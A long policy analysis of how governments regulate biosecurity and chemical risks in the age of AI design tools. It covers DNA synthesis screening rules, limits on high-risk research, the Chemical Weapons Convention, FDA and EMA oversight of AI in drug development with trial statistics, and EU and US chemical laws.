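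A DNA synthesis company that doesn't screen its orders can sell more cheaply and deliver faster. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article for The Scientist. He says that companies like his sometimes turn away revenue, and that rivals who don't screen may win the order. He would benefit if the law forced those rivals to bear the same cost, but he can still be right about the incentive.

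Screening software also needs constant maintenance. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found in computer tests that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could escape detection. Screening companies distributed fixes before the study was published. Hindustan Times notes that the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, sets out its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave about 28% of suppliers that either don't screen or miss dangerous sequences. Monrad and colleagues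 therefore add that public information should not let a malicious buyer work out which suppliers those are.

### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats.

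The policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must do the following:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, a nucleotide being one letter of the genetic code
- use screening software or a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
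- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the definition of a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get such sequences past them. Under the 2024 framework that NSTM-6 replaces, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so suppliers will no longer decide alone whether to report an unusual order.

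Benchtop machines have been a weak point because a laboratory that owns one doesn't need to order from anyone. Under the new policy, a machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Buyers who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by recipients of public money. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

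Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes it but expects it to create much more work for university biosafety officers. Universities will probably have to check that every laboratory buys from the right suppliers, because one careless purchase could endanger everyone's grants.

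### What the policy leaves out

Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, President Trump's executive order of May 2025, which led to NSTM-6, called for both enforcement and an extension to organisations without federal funding. NSTM-6 provides the enforcement but only "encourages" the extension. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward, but those with only private customers have little reason to start screening.

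Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, points out in Wang's report that the machine rules apply only to new devices. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it. She also worries that the policy covers only the United States and only one of several routes to a dangerous pathogen. She would like more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

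NIST may not have the money to do its part. Its duties under NSTM-6 are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the funds are certain. No supplier can qualify until screeners are verified, so a delay at NIST would hold up everything else.

A later president could also revoke the policy, as has happened before. According to the newsletter writer aghuff in *The Design*, an executive order in October 2023 required screening, another revoked it in January 2025, and a third ordered a replacement that May. The 2024 framework was due to introduce a stricter standard on 13 October 2026, requiring suppliers to flag sequences based on what they do rather than what they resemble. Eleven days before that date, the promised guidance had still not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The White House replaced the whole framework three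 weeks later. Suppliers therefore have good reason to wait and see which rule lasts before spending money on better software.

### Laws that would cover everyone

A statute would be harder to revoke and could reach private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026, joined by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. It includes biosecurity rules along with measures to help the industry.

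| | Who must screen | How authorities enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Suppliers to federally funded US life scientists | Loss of the buyer's funding | Taking effect in stages |
| S. 3741 | All suppliers to US customers | Commerce Department rules, audits and tests | Bill in the Senate |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers on the EU market | Authorities in each member state | Proposal |

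S. 3741 would also set up a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools and order a review of all federal powers in this area, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to beat the screening. NTI wants Congress to combine it with H.R. 10197, a House bill that also has bipartisan support. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, and the Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules.

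Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and will then have to be reintroduced, unless Congress passes them very soon. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress.

Political support for mandatory screening and record-keeping is unusually wide. Life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter of 3 June 2026 calling for both, according to GEN's *Open Letter*, and ChinaTalk adds the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI executives have an obvious interest in such a law, since DNA suppliers would bear nearly all of the cost. But the suppliers want it too, so the executives' self-interest is a weak argument against it.

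*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Large suppliers could favour requirements that they already meet and that a small competitor cannot afford. This is a reason to watch how officials write the rules. Gammack is more worried about a patchwork of state laws, which California's Assembly Bill 1864 could start.

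About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so a purely American law would leave a large gap. Hopkins thinks access to the American market might spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to comply. This would not reach suppliers who sell only at home. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the AI talks between the United States and China, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it and both would be safer.

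### Research the US government will no longer fund

A funder can also refuse to pay for an experiment before anyone orders material. On 28 July 2026 the White House published its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which restricts certain research abroad and dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the policy targets changes that could make a pathogen more harmful. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the policy is based on the possible consequences of the work, while earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens.

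The policy bars federal money for seven kinds of research, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). These include work that could help a pathogen spread or escape the immune system, and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. The ban also covers "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. Scientists and universities must identify risky projects themselves. An independent board then reviews these projects, instead of the agency that funds them. Those who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for five years.

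A list is easy to apply but misses anything new, a serious defect when a model can propose sequences that don't exist in nature. A rule about consequences covers new sequences but forces scientists to predict what a reviewer will consider dangerous. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gronvall believes the policy will discourage infectious disease research in general. Her fear has some basis, since the government suspended 40 projects under the same executive order in 2025 and they remain suspended. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and whose drug-resistant form is among WHO's top priorities for new antibiotics.

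The policy gave agencies until 25 November to publish detailed guidance, which will largely determine how much legitimate work the policy stops. It cannot cover privately funded research unless Congress passes a law. For AI, the White House plans only to have a group of officials monitor its use in biology, including research done entirely on computers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A team that uses a model to propose changes to a virus may therefore not need permission until it wants to make what it has designed.

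### The ban on chemical weapons

Small molecules have no genetic sequence to screen. In 2022, scientists at a small American company reported that a model they used to find medicines could also propose large numbers of highly toxic compounds. They did not make any of the compounds, and turning a proposed compound into a weapon would take much more work, but many were not on any government's list of controlled chemicals.

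The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers such compounds anyway. Under its general-purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or research, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Mechlorethamine, for example, is both a nitrogen mustard that the convention lists as a weapon and a cancer medicine. A hospital may keep enough for its patients, but a warehouse full of it would be very hard to justify as a medical supply. The same test applies to new molecules proposed by a model.

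The Chemical Weapons Convention's criterion of intent works well as law but poorly for detection, because inspectors cannot observe intent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention for its 193 member countries, inspects mainly the chemicals on the convention's lists and the factories that declare them. A contract laboratory that checks orders against lists will not find a new compound on them. Member countries must make the ban part of their criminal law, so someone who makes a new poison can be prosecuted, but police usually need a tip-off first.

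The OPCW held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and its scientific advisers have since set up a working group on the subject. The advisers could usefully consider how a chemical version of synthesis screening would work, for instance by using a model to estimate the toxicity of custom orders. Like other scoring models, such a model would be least reliable on new chemistry. It would also flag many cancer drugs, because they work by poisoning cells.

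The Chemical Weapons Convention places no burden on most chemists and a modest one on factories that handle listed chemicals, which must submit declarations and admit inspectors. However, the inspections are designed around known weapons.

### How much to keep open

People who favour open tools point out that outsiders must be able to examine a model to find its faults, and that the same models help scientists design vaccines and treatments. Restrictions also tend to favour those who are already rich. Opponents reply that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, and that the harm from one malicious user's success could outweigh the benefits of many useful projects. Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends on what the tool can do. A model that predicts whether a compound will block the malaria parasite has little potential for misuse, while one trained on data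 that would be classed as level 4 has a great deal.

Restricting orders has a clear advantage over restricting models, because a supplier can catch a dangerous sequence whether it came from an AI model, a scientific paper or a skilled person working alone, and most legitimate customers lose only a little time. Mandatory screening would therefore let governments leave most design tools open and require managed access only for the few that could help someone make something much worse than anything in nature. The argument is weaker for chemicals, where no comparable check exists, and for sequences so new that screeners don't recognise them.

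Screening and managed access can exclude people unfairly. A reviewer in Boston can confirm that a customer works at Harvard, but may never have heard of a university in Malawi. Developers and suppliers could publish their approval rates and waiting times by country, which would expose the problem without helping malicious buyers. They could not be as open about which screening tests a supplier failed, because that could help those buyers avoid detection.

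Poorer countries also have to pay for up-to-date screening. Hindustan Times suggests that India, whose drug industry has long experience of meeting foreign inspectors' demands, could provide it cheaply to laboratories across the Global South. If nobody does, small suppliers there will have to buy screening from richer countries or go without, and those without it may attract customers that other suppliers have refused.

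## Testing and authorising medicines designed with AI

An honest company can sell a drug that injures patients, a risk that synthesis screening and managed access do not address. Regulators reduce this risk by requiring evidence before a medicine goes on sale, and they require nearly all of the same evidence whether the molecule came from a plant, a chemist or a model.

### What a drug regulator checks

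Before anyone takes a new drug, the company must show the regulator how it makes the compound, how the compound affected animals (usually two species), and what dose the first volunteers will receive. In the United States, the trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee checks that volunteers will understand the risks. After phase 3, the company submits the whole record and applies for authorisation. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses on individual patients' data, inspectors visit factories and trial sites, and reviewers judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm for the patients the label describes.

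Testing and authorisation examine the compound. If a drug damages the liver, blood tests show it however the molecule was found. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, and its US counterpart, the FDA, give the standard in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). A drug must have demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety, and its benefits must outweigh its risks.

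A molecule's origin still matters a little, because a model can propose a structure with no close relatives or a target that no drug has acted on. Reviewers then have less past experience to go on than they do for a drug that resembles an older one, where decades of experience indicate the likely side effects. Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial of rentosertib, said in a release from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had previously linked the drug's target, the protein TNIK, to fibrosis.

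### Why design models fall outside the rules

The main American document on this subject is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but excludes drug discovery and administrative uses such as drafting an application.

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts AI that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A general chatbot doesn't qualify because its developer offers it for general use, but the Act doesn't require the developer to check the molecules that chemists design with it. Even after discovery, most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle will fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

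If testing can detect a molecule's harms, a bad molecule should fail, and reviewing the model that designed it would add paperwork without protecting anyone. But design models may make the tests less informative. A team can train its model to avoid the warning signs that standard toxicity tests pick up. Those signs often predict real harm, so this is mostly an improvement. However, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when the molecule was selected to pass it, and a model could keep improving its scores without reducing the harms those tests miss. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Regulators could guard against it with little extra work by asking which test results the team used in training and requesting one test that it did not use.

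### The FDA's seven steps

The rules apply once a model's output replaces or supports evidence about patients. The FDA guidance covers uses of AI like Sanofi's, which let the company skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig. The agency explains its method with an imaginary Drug A, which sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In the example, earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the drug's developer now wants to use a model to identify those who can safely go home.

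1. Define the question. Here it is which participants are at low enough risk to leave.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence counts. The company proposes that the model alone will decide, from each participant's characteristics and laboratory results.
3. Assess the model's risk, which combines its influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong one. Both are high here, since nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone at home.
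4. Plan how to show that the model is credible, by describing its design, its training data and how the company will test it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, improve the model, or give up that use.

The third step determines how much work the other steps involve. In the FDA's other example, a camera system checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could harm patients, but the factory also measures a sample from every batch by hand, so the model has little influence and its risk is only medium. This gives companies a sensible incentive to keep an independent check, because doing so can reduce their regulatory burden.

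The FDA guidance is not binding. The agency marked it "Draft — Not for Implementation" in January 2025, and even a final version would only make recommendations. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, still called it a draft in May 2026, and the US health department's entry for the document still listed it as a draft in July.

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA agreed ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs:

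- human-centred design
- an approach based on risk
- adherence to legal, ethical and technical standards
- a clear context of use
- expertise in both the AI and its subject
- documented and well-governed data
- sound practice in building models
- performance tests that include the people who use the system
- monitoring throughout the model's life
- clear information for users and patients

The risk and context principles repeat the American draft in fewer words. The last principle goes further by asking companies to explain a model's limits to patients in plain language. The principles start with laboratory and animal safety studies, so they also leave out discovery. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, they are not formal guidance for industry but suggest what future guidance will contain.

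### Rentosertib in 71 patients

Rentosertib's phase 2a trial is the best published test of a drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. Patients kept taking their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports the safety results.

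| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The trial measured lung function by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Without treatment, this usually falls by around 200 ml a year as the disease scars the lungs. In the 60 mg once-daily group it rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 ml, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml. The difference between the groups was about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from these intervals gives an interval for the difference that just includes zero. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although patients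 in the 60 mg group reported less trouble with coughing.

Serious adverse events were most common in the group with the best lung function, affecting seven of 18 patients, compared with three of 17 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on these events, at least seven of the ten affected patients would be in the drug group by chance about one time in six. So the trial doesn't show that the higher dose is dangerous, but it can't rule that out either. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

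The earlier trial of rentosertib mainly tested safety over a short period, and its results justify a larger one. The phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service. It compares the drug with a placebo, and its main measure is the decline in forced vital capacity, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

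### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

At AI-focused biotech companies, 45% of drugs advance from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS. In its summary, PYMNTS cautions that this is "based on limited clinical data" but gives no sample size.

An earlier comparison, whose sample size is known, gave a similar answer. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies, analysed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials, according to ProMarket. Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* presents their findings as a sign that benefits are beginning to appear. The phase 2 success rate was 40%, but from only ten trials, according to PitchBook's *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025). If AI made no difference and the true rate were 29%, ten trials would still produce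 four or more successes about a third of the time. A study would need nearly 70 completed trials to have a good chance of telling 45% from 29%, and Haque and Sai-Palm found only eight.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Wright and colleagues call 40% in line with historical averages, but their table lists the current industry rate as 29%, based on trials from 2011 to 2020.

Selection could explain the rest of the gap. Most AI programmes at small companies design molecules for known targets, as Roland reports, and such drugs should succeed more often than those with untested targets. Success rates also differ greatly between diseases, so a group with fewer cancer drugs would look better than the industry as a whole. Advancing a drug is partly a business decision, so a company with one drug and plenty of investors' money may start phase 3 on results that would lead a large company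 to stop. Firms can also drop the AI label from a drug that fails.

Roland's team removed some of these problems by checking that each programme had really used AI and comparing it with programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the rate for their peers, while phase 2 success rates were about the same. Roland argues that even the equal phase 2 result is encouraging, because more of the drugs would have failed at that stage if AI had only pushed weak drugs through phase 1. That reading is fair, but the sample is again small. Insilico's co-chief executive, who would benefit from claiming otherwise, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate.

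### What a trial is too small to show

Even a successful phase 3 trial leaves rare harms undiscovered. If a drug injures one patient in 5,000, each patient has a 4,999 in 5,000 chance of escaping that injury. The chance that all *n* patients who take the drug escape is:

chance of seeing no case = (1 − 1/5,000)^*n*

If a drug injures one in 5,000 patients, the chance that no one is injured in a trial of 3,000 patients is about 55%, and in a trial of 1,500 it is about 74%. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 will be injured.

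| Patients injured by the drug | No case among 320 | No case among 1,500 | No case among 3,000 | Cases in a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 94% | 74% | 55% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 86% | 74% | 100 |

These figures count only people who take the drug, so a trial of 3,000 that gives half of them a placebo belongs in the 1,500 column. Even if all 320 patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial took the drug, the trial would have a 73% chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. The actual chance is higher because some will take the placebo. A company would have to treat 15,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of the one-in-5,000 harm.

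One case of harm would rarely show whether a medicine caused it. Trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, recorded a dangerous bowel blockage in five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. American doctors began using the vaccine in 1998 and reported more cases within a year, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The risk was about one in 10,000, so the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

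### One pivotal trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually expected two convincing trials before it approved a drug, though it often accepted one for cancers and rare diseases. In early 2026 it made a single adequate and well-controlled trial its default for new drugs. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological medicines, predicted a "surge in drug development" and much lower costs. BioWorld doubts this because foreign regulators and insurers may still want more evidence. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists draft guidance on demonstrating effectiveness, published on 24 June, after Makary had left.

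The case for requiring only one trial to show that a drug works is stronger than it first appears. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug passes one trial about one time in 40 and two trials about one time in 1,600. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 3, half of them work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that does. If regulators required one trial, they would approve 45 good drugs and about one useless one. Requiring two would keep out the useless drug but also reject four or five of the good ones. This assumes that chance is the only source of error. A trial can also go wrong because it recruited unusual patients or measured an outcome that matters little to them, and a second trial run by other doctors can expose that.

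The loss of safety is clearer. If each trial gives the drug to 1,500 people, dropping one of the two raises the chance of missing the one-in-5,000 harm from 55% to 74%. The company saves the price of a trial, while the first people to use the drug after approval bear the extra risk. Even two trials would probably miss the harm, so the old rule gave limited protection against rare injuries. The FDA could allow one trial for effectiveness and still set a minimum number of people who must have taken the drug.

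### Approving first and confirming later

Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if it promises to complete further trials. The United States introduced its version, accelerated approval, in 1992 after AIDS patients campaigned for faster access to medicines. The EU followed in 2006. China also approved Mprosevir conditionally. By separate counts, the FDA granted 93 accelerated approvals for cancer uses in the 25 years to 2017 and 129 between 2013 and 2023.

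Many medicines given accelerated approval are not later shown to benefit patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approved cancer uses of such medicines for more than five years. Later trials confirmed a benefit to patients for 43% of them.

Regulators can also be slow to withdraw drugs that fail later trials. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. The required confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It should do so routinely, because patients are less willing to risk being given a placebo once they can get the drug on prescription.

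### Watching a drug after approval

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely on post-market surveillance. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to a national database. Analysts look for problems reported more often with one drug than with others and check them against insurance claims or hospital records, which also show how many people took the drug. The regulator can change the label, restrict the drug or suspend it.

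Most side effects never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, the 200 injuries among a million users would produce 12 reports. Twelve reports of a very unusual condition might raise an alarm, but twelve reports of heart attacks would not, because many people have heart attacks anyway.

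Surveillance can also fail after a warning arrives. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and sold Vioxx until 2004, when another trial confirmed the danger. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck had the best data and the most to lose from a finding of harm, so an independent body should be able to order and run safety studies at the manufacturer's expense.

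Companies increasingly use AI to sort reports of side effects, and they remain responsible for safety surveillance whatever technology they use. The FDA guidance notes that they generally keep the documentation for such systems and show it to the agency on request, for example at an inspection. The agency may therefore not examine a model that overlooks a pattern of injuries until an inspector asks about it.

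### People who die waiting

The strongest argument for faster approval is that people die while waiting for effective drugs. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease, and a new drug would cut each one's risk of dying within a year by one percentage point. Delaying the drug by a year would lead to 1,000 more deaths. If the hidden one-in-5,000 harm is always fatal, the drug would kill 20 of the 100,000. Even if only 43% of such drugs worked, the drug would be expected to prevent 430 deaths and cause 20. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, it would be wrong to hold back a promising drug until 15,000 people had tried it.

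The same calculation favours more testing when a disease is mild or good treatments already exist. A new hay fever pill that arrives a year early saves almost no lives, too few to offset the 20 deaths. A drug that doesn't work can also displace one that does, and the health service still pays for it. The evidence required should therefore depend on how sick the patients are and what other treatments they can take. Whether AI designed the drug should make no difference, except where a new target or structure means less is known at the start.

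Early patients can reasonably accept more risk if someone tells them about it. When 1,500 people have taken a drug and none has suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500, and the label could say so. A registry that follows the first 15,000 users would be likely to catch a harm that affects one user in 5,000 long before a million people had taken the drug. If the registry led the regulator to act after 100,000 people had used the drug, about 20 would have been injured, instead of 200 among a million users. The company saves money on trials, so it should pay for the registry. Some of those 20 people may also have a claim to compensation.

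### Ten similar drugs

There are not yet enough AI-designed drugs to overwhelm regulators. Wright and colleagues put the chance that a drug entering trials reaches the market at 7.9% today, and expect 17.7% if AI's early results hold. At those rates, the 129 AI-enabled drugs in trials in March 2026 would lead to roughly 10 to 23 approvals, spread over many years. Worldwide, 79 new medicines reached patients in 2025 alone, according to Roland. Ten times as many AI drugs in trials might add 10 to 23 approvals a year, which regulators could probably manage if they hired more staff. American companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of review, but the health department announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, and experienced reviewers take years to replace. The agency's own generative AI tools may not make up for the lost staff soon, since Singh notes that early versions reportedly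 invented information.

Having many similar drugs on the market could be a bigger problem for detecting side effects than for regulators' workload. Cheap design makes it easier for ten companies to develop slightly different molecules for the same target. If one drug has a million users and injures 200 of them, doctors might report 12 of the injuries. If those users are split evenly among ten drugs that cause the same injury at the same rate, each drug produces about 20 injuries and one report, and analysts who look at each drug separately will probably miss the problem. Regulators should therefore pool reports for drugs that act on the same target, although some harms come from a drug's particular structure and won't be shared by the others.

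The ten companies would also compete for trial patients. Ten separate trials, each with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on placebo, would need 30,000 volunteers, whereas one joint trial with a single placebo group would need 16,500. The joint trial would also let doctors compare the drugs reliably, which separate placebo trials would not. Companies dislike such comparisons because only one of the ten drugs can come first, but a public funder that pays for the trials can insist on a joint trial.

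## Testing and authorising industrial chemicals, materials and enzymes

Someone who takes a new medicine has agreed to the risk, may benefit from the drug and can stop taking it. None of this is true of a person whose tap water contains a coating chemical from a factory upstream. Companies cannot test such a chemical on volunteers, because the volunteers would get no benefit that justified the risk. Regulators therefore have to infer a safe level for people from data on animals, cells and similar molecules.

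Doctors can stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful, and most drugs leave the body within days or weeks. Some industrial chemicals, however, last for decades in soil and groundwater, and any cancers they cause may appear years after exposure began. The argument for giving dying patients a drug on limited evidence therefore doesn't apply to industrial chemicals. Their benefits go mostly to the company and its customers, while other people bear much of the risk. Even so, the law usually requires less evidence for an industrial chemical than for a medicine.

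### Who has to prove what

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has applied since 2007. It requires manufacturers and importers to gather information on their chemicals and register it in a central database, as SCI's *EU REACH regulation* explains. Registration starts at one tonne a year per company, and the data requirements rise with the tonnage. At one tonne, a company must supply basic test results, such as whether the substance mutates bacteria or poisons water fleas. At 10 tonnes it must add a 28-day study of repeated doses in animals, and at 100 tonnes a 90-day study and a study of effects on unborn young. Above 1,000 tonnes it usually has to provide more data on reproduction.

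Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company can start producing a substance three weeks after submitting its registration file unless the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) objects. ECHA checks that the file is complete but does not approve the substance. Detailed checks come later and cover only some files. ECHA found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the 286 files it checked in 2018. The rate across all files is probably lower, because ECHA picks out files that look weak. REACH also exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics and many coatings, so many new materials never need registering.

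In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires a company to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a pre-manufacture notice 90 days before it starts production. The company submits whatever safety data it has, and the law sets no minimum. EDF, an American environmental campaign group, reported that 67% of notices contained no test data and 85% no health data. These figures appear to predate the law's 2016 reform, which did not add a minimum set of tests. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2005 that EPA filled the gaps by comparing each new chemical with tested molecules of similar structure. AI toxicity models use a more elaborate version of this method, which works worst for molecules unlike any already tested.

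Before the 2016 reform, a company could go ahead with a new chemical if EPA did nothing for 90 days. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate hearing that 80% of new chemicals between 1976 and 2016 went on the market without a formal safety review (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). In some cases EPA was fairly confident about the chemical, and in others it ran out of time. EPA must now make a formal finding on each new chemical before production starts. According to GAO, it typically did so within 90 days less than 10% of the time.

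| | EU (REACH) | United States (TSCA) |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | One tonne a year per company | Any new chemical, with exemptions |
| Safety tests | A minimum set, rising with tonnage | Whatever the company already has |
| Approval before production | None | A finding by EPA |
| Restricting a chemical later | Authorities must show the risk | EPA must show the risk |

### Two reforms that stalled

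The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020. A board that vets the Commission's proposals rejected the draft on 26 September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that chemical companies welcomed the decision and campaign groups opposed it.

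The Commission now plans to update technical details without new legislation and to improve enforcement. The case for better enforcement is strong, since inspectors in 29 countries found in 2,603 checks that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Stricter data requirements would not affect importers who ignore the existing ones. But plans to require the registration of polymers now appear to have been dropped, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026), and better enforcement cannot make up for that. National Law Review's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances* (2026) reports that the Commission also missed a June 2026 deadline to add more than 100 hormone-disrupting and persistent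 substances to the EU's binding hazard list. Britain, which has its own version of REACH, plans to cut the hazard data that companies routinely submit when they re-register existing chemicals.

In the United States, both houses of Congress published draft reforms of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in early 2026. The House draft would revise many parts of the law, while the Senate draft deals mainly with new chemicals, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). The main dispute was over how sure EPA must be before it restricts a new chemical. EPA can currently act if the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". The Senate draft would require it to find that an unreasonable risk is more likely than not.

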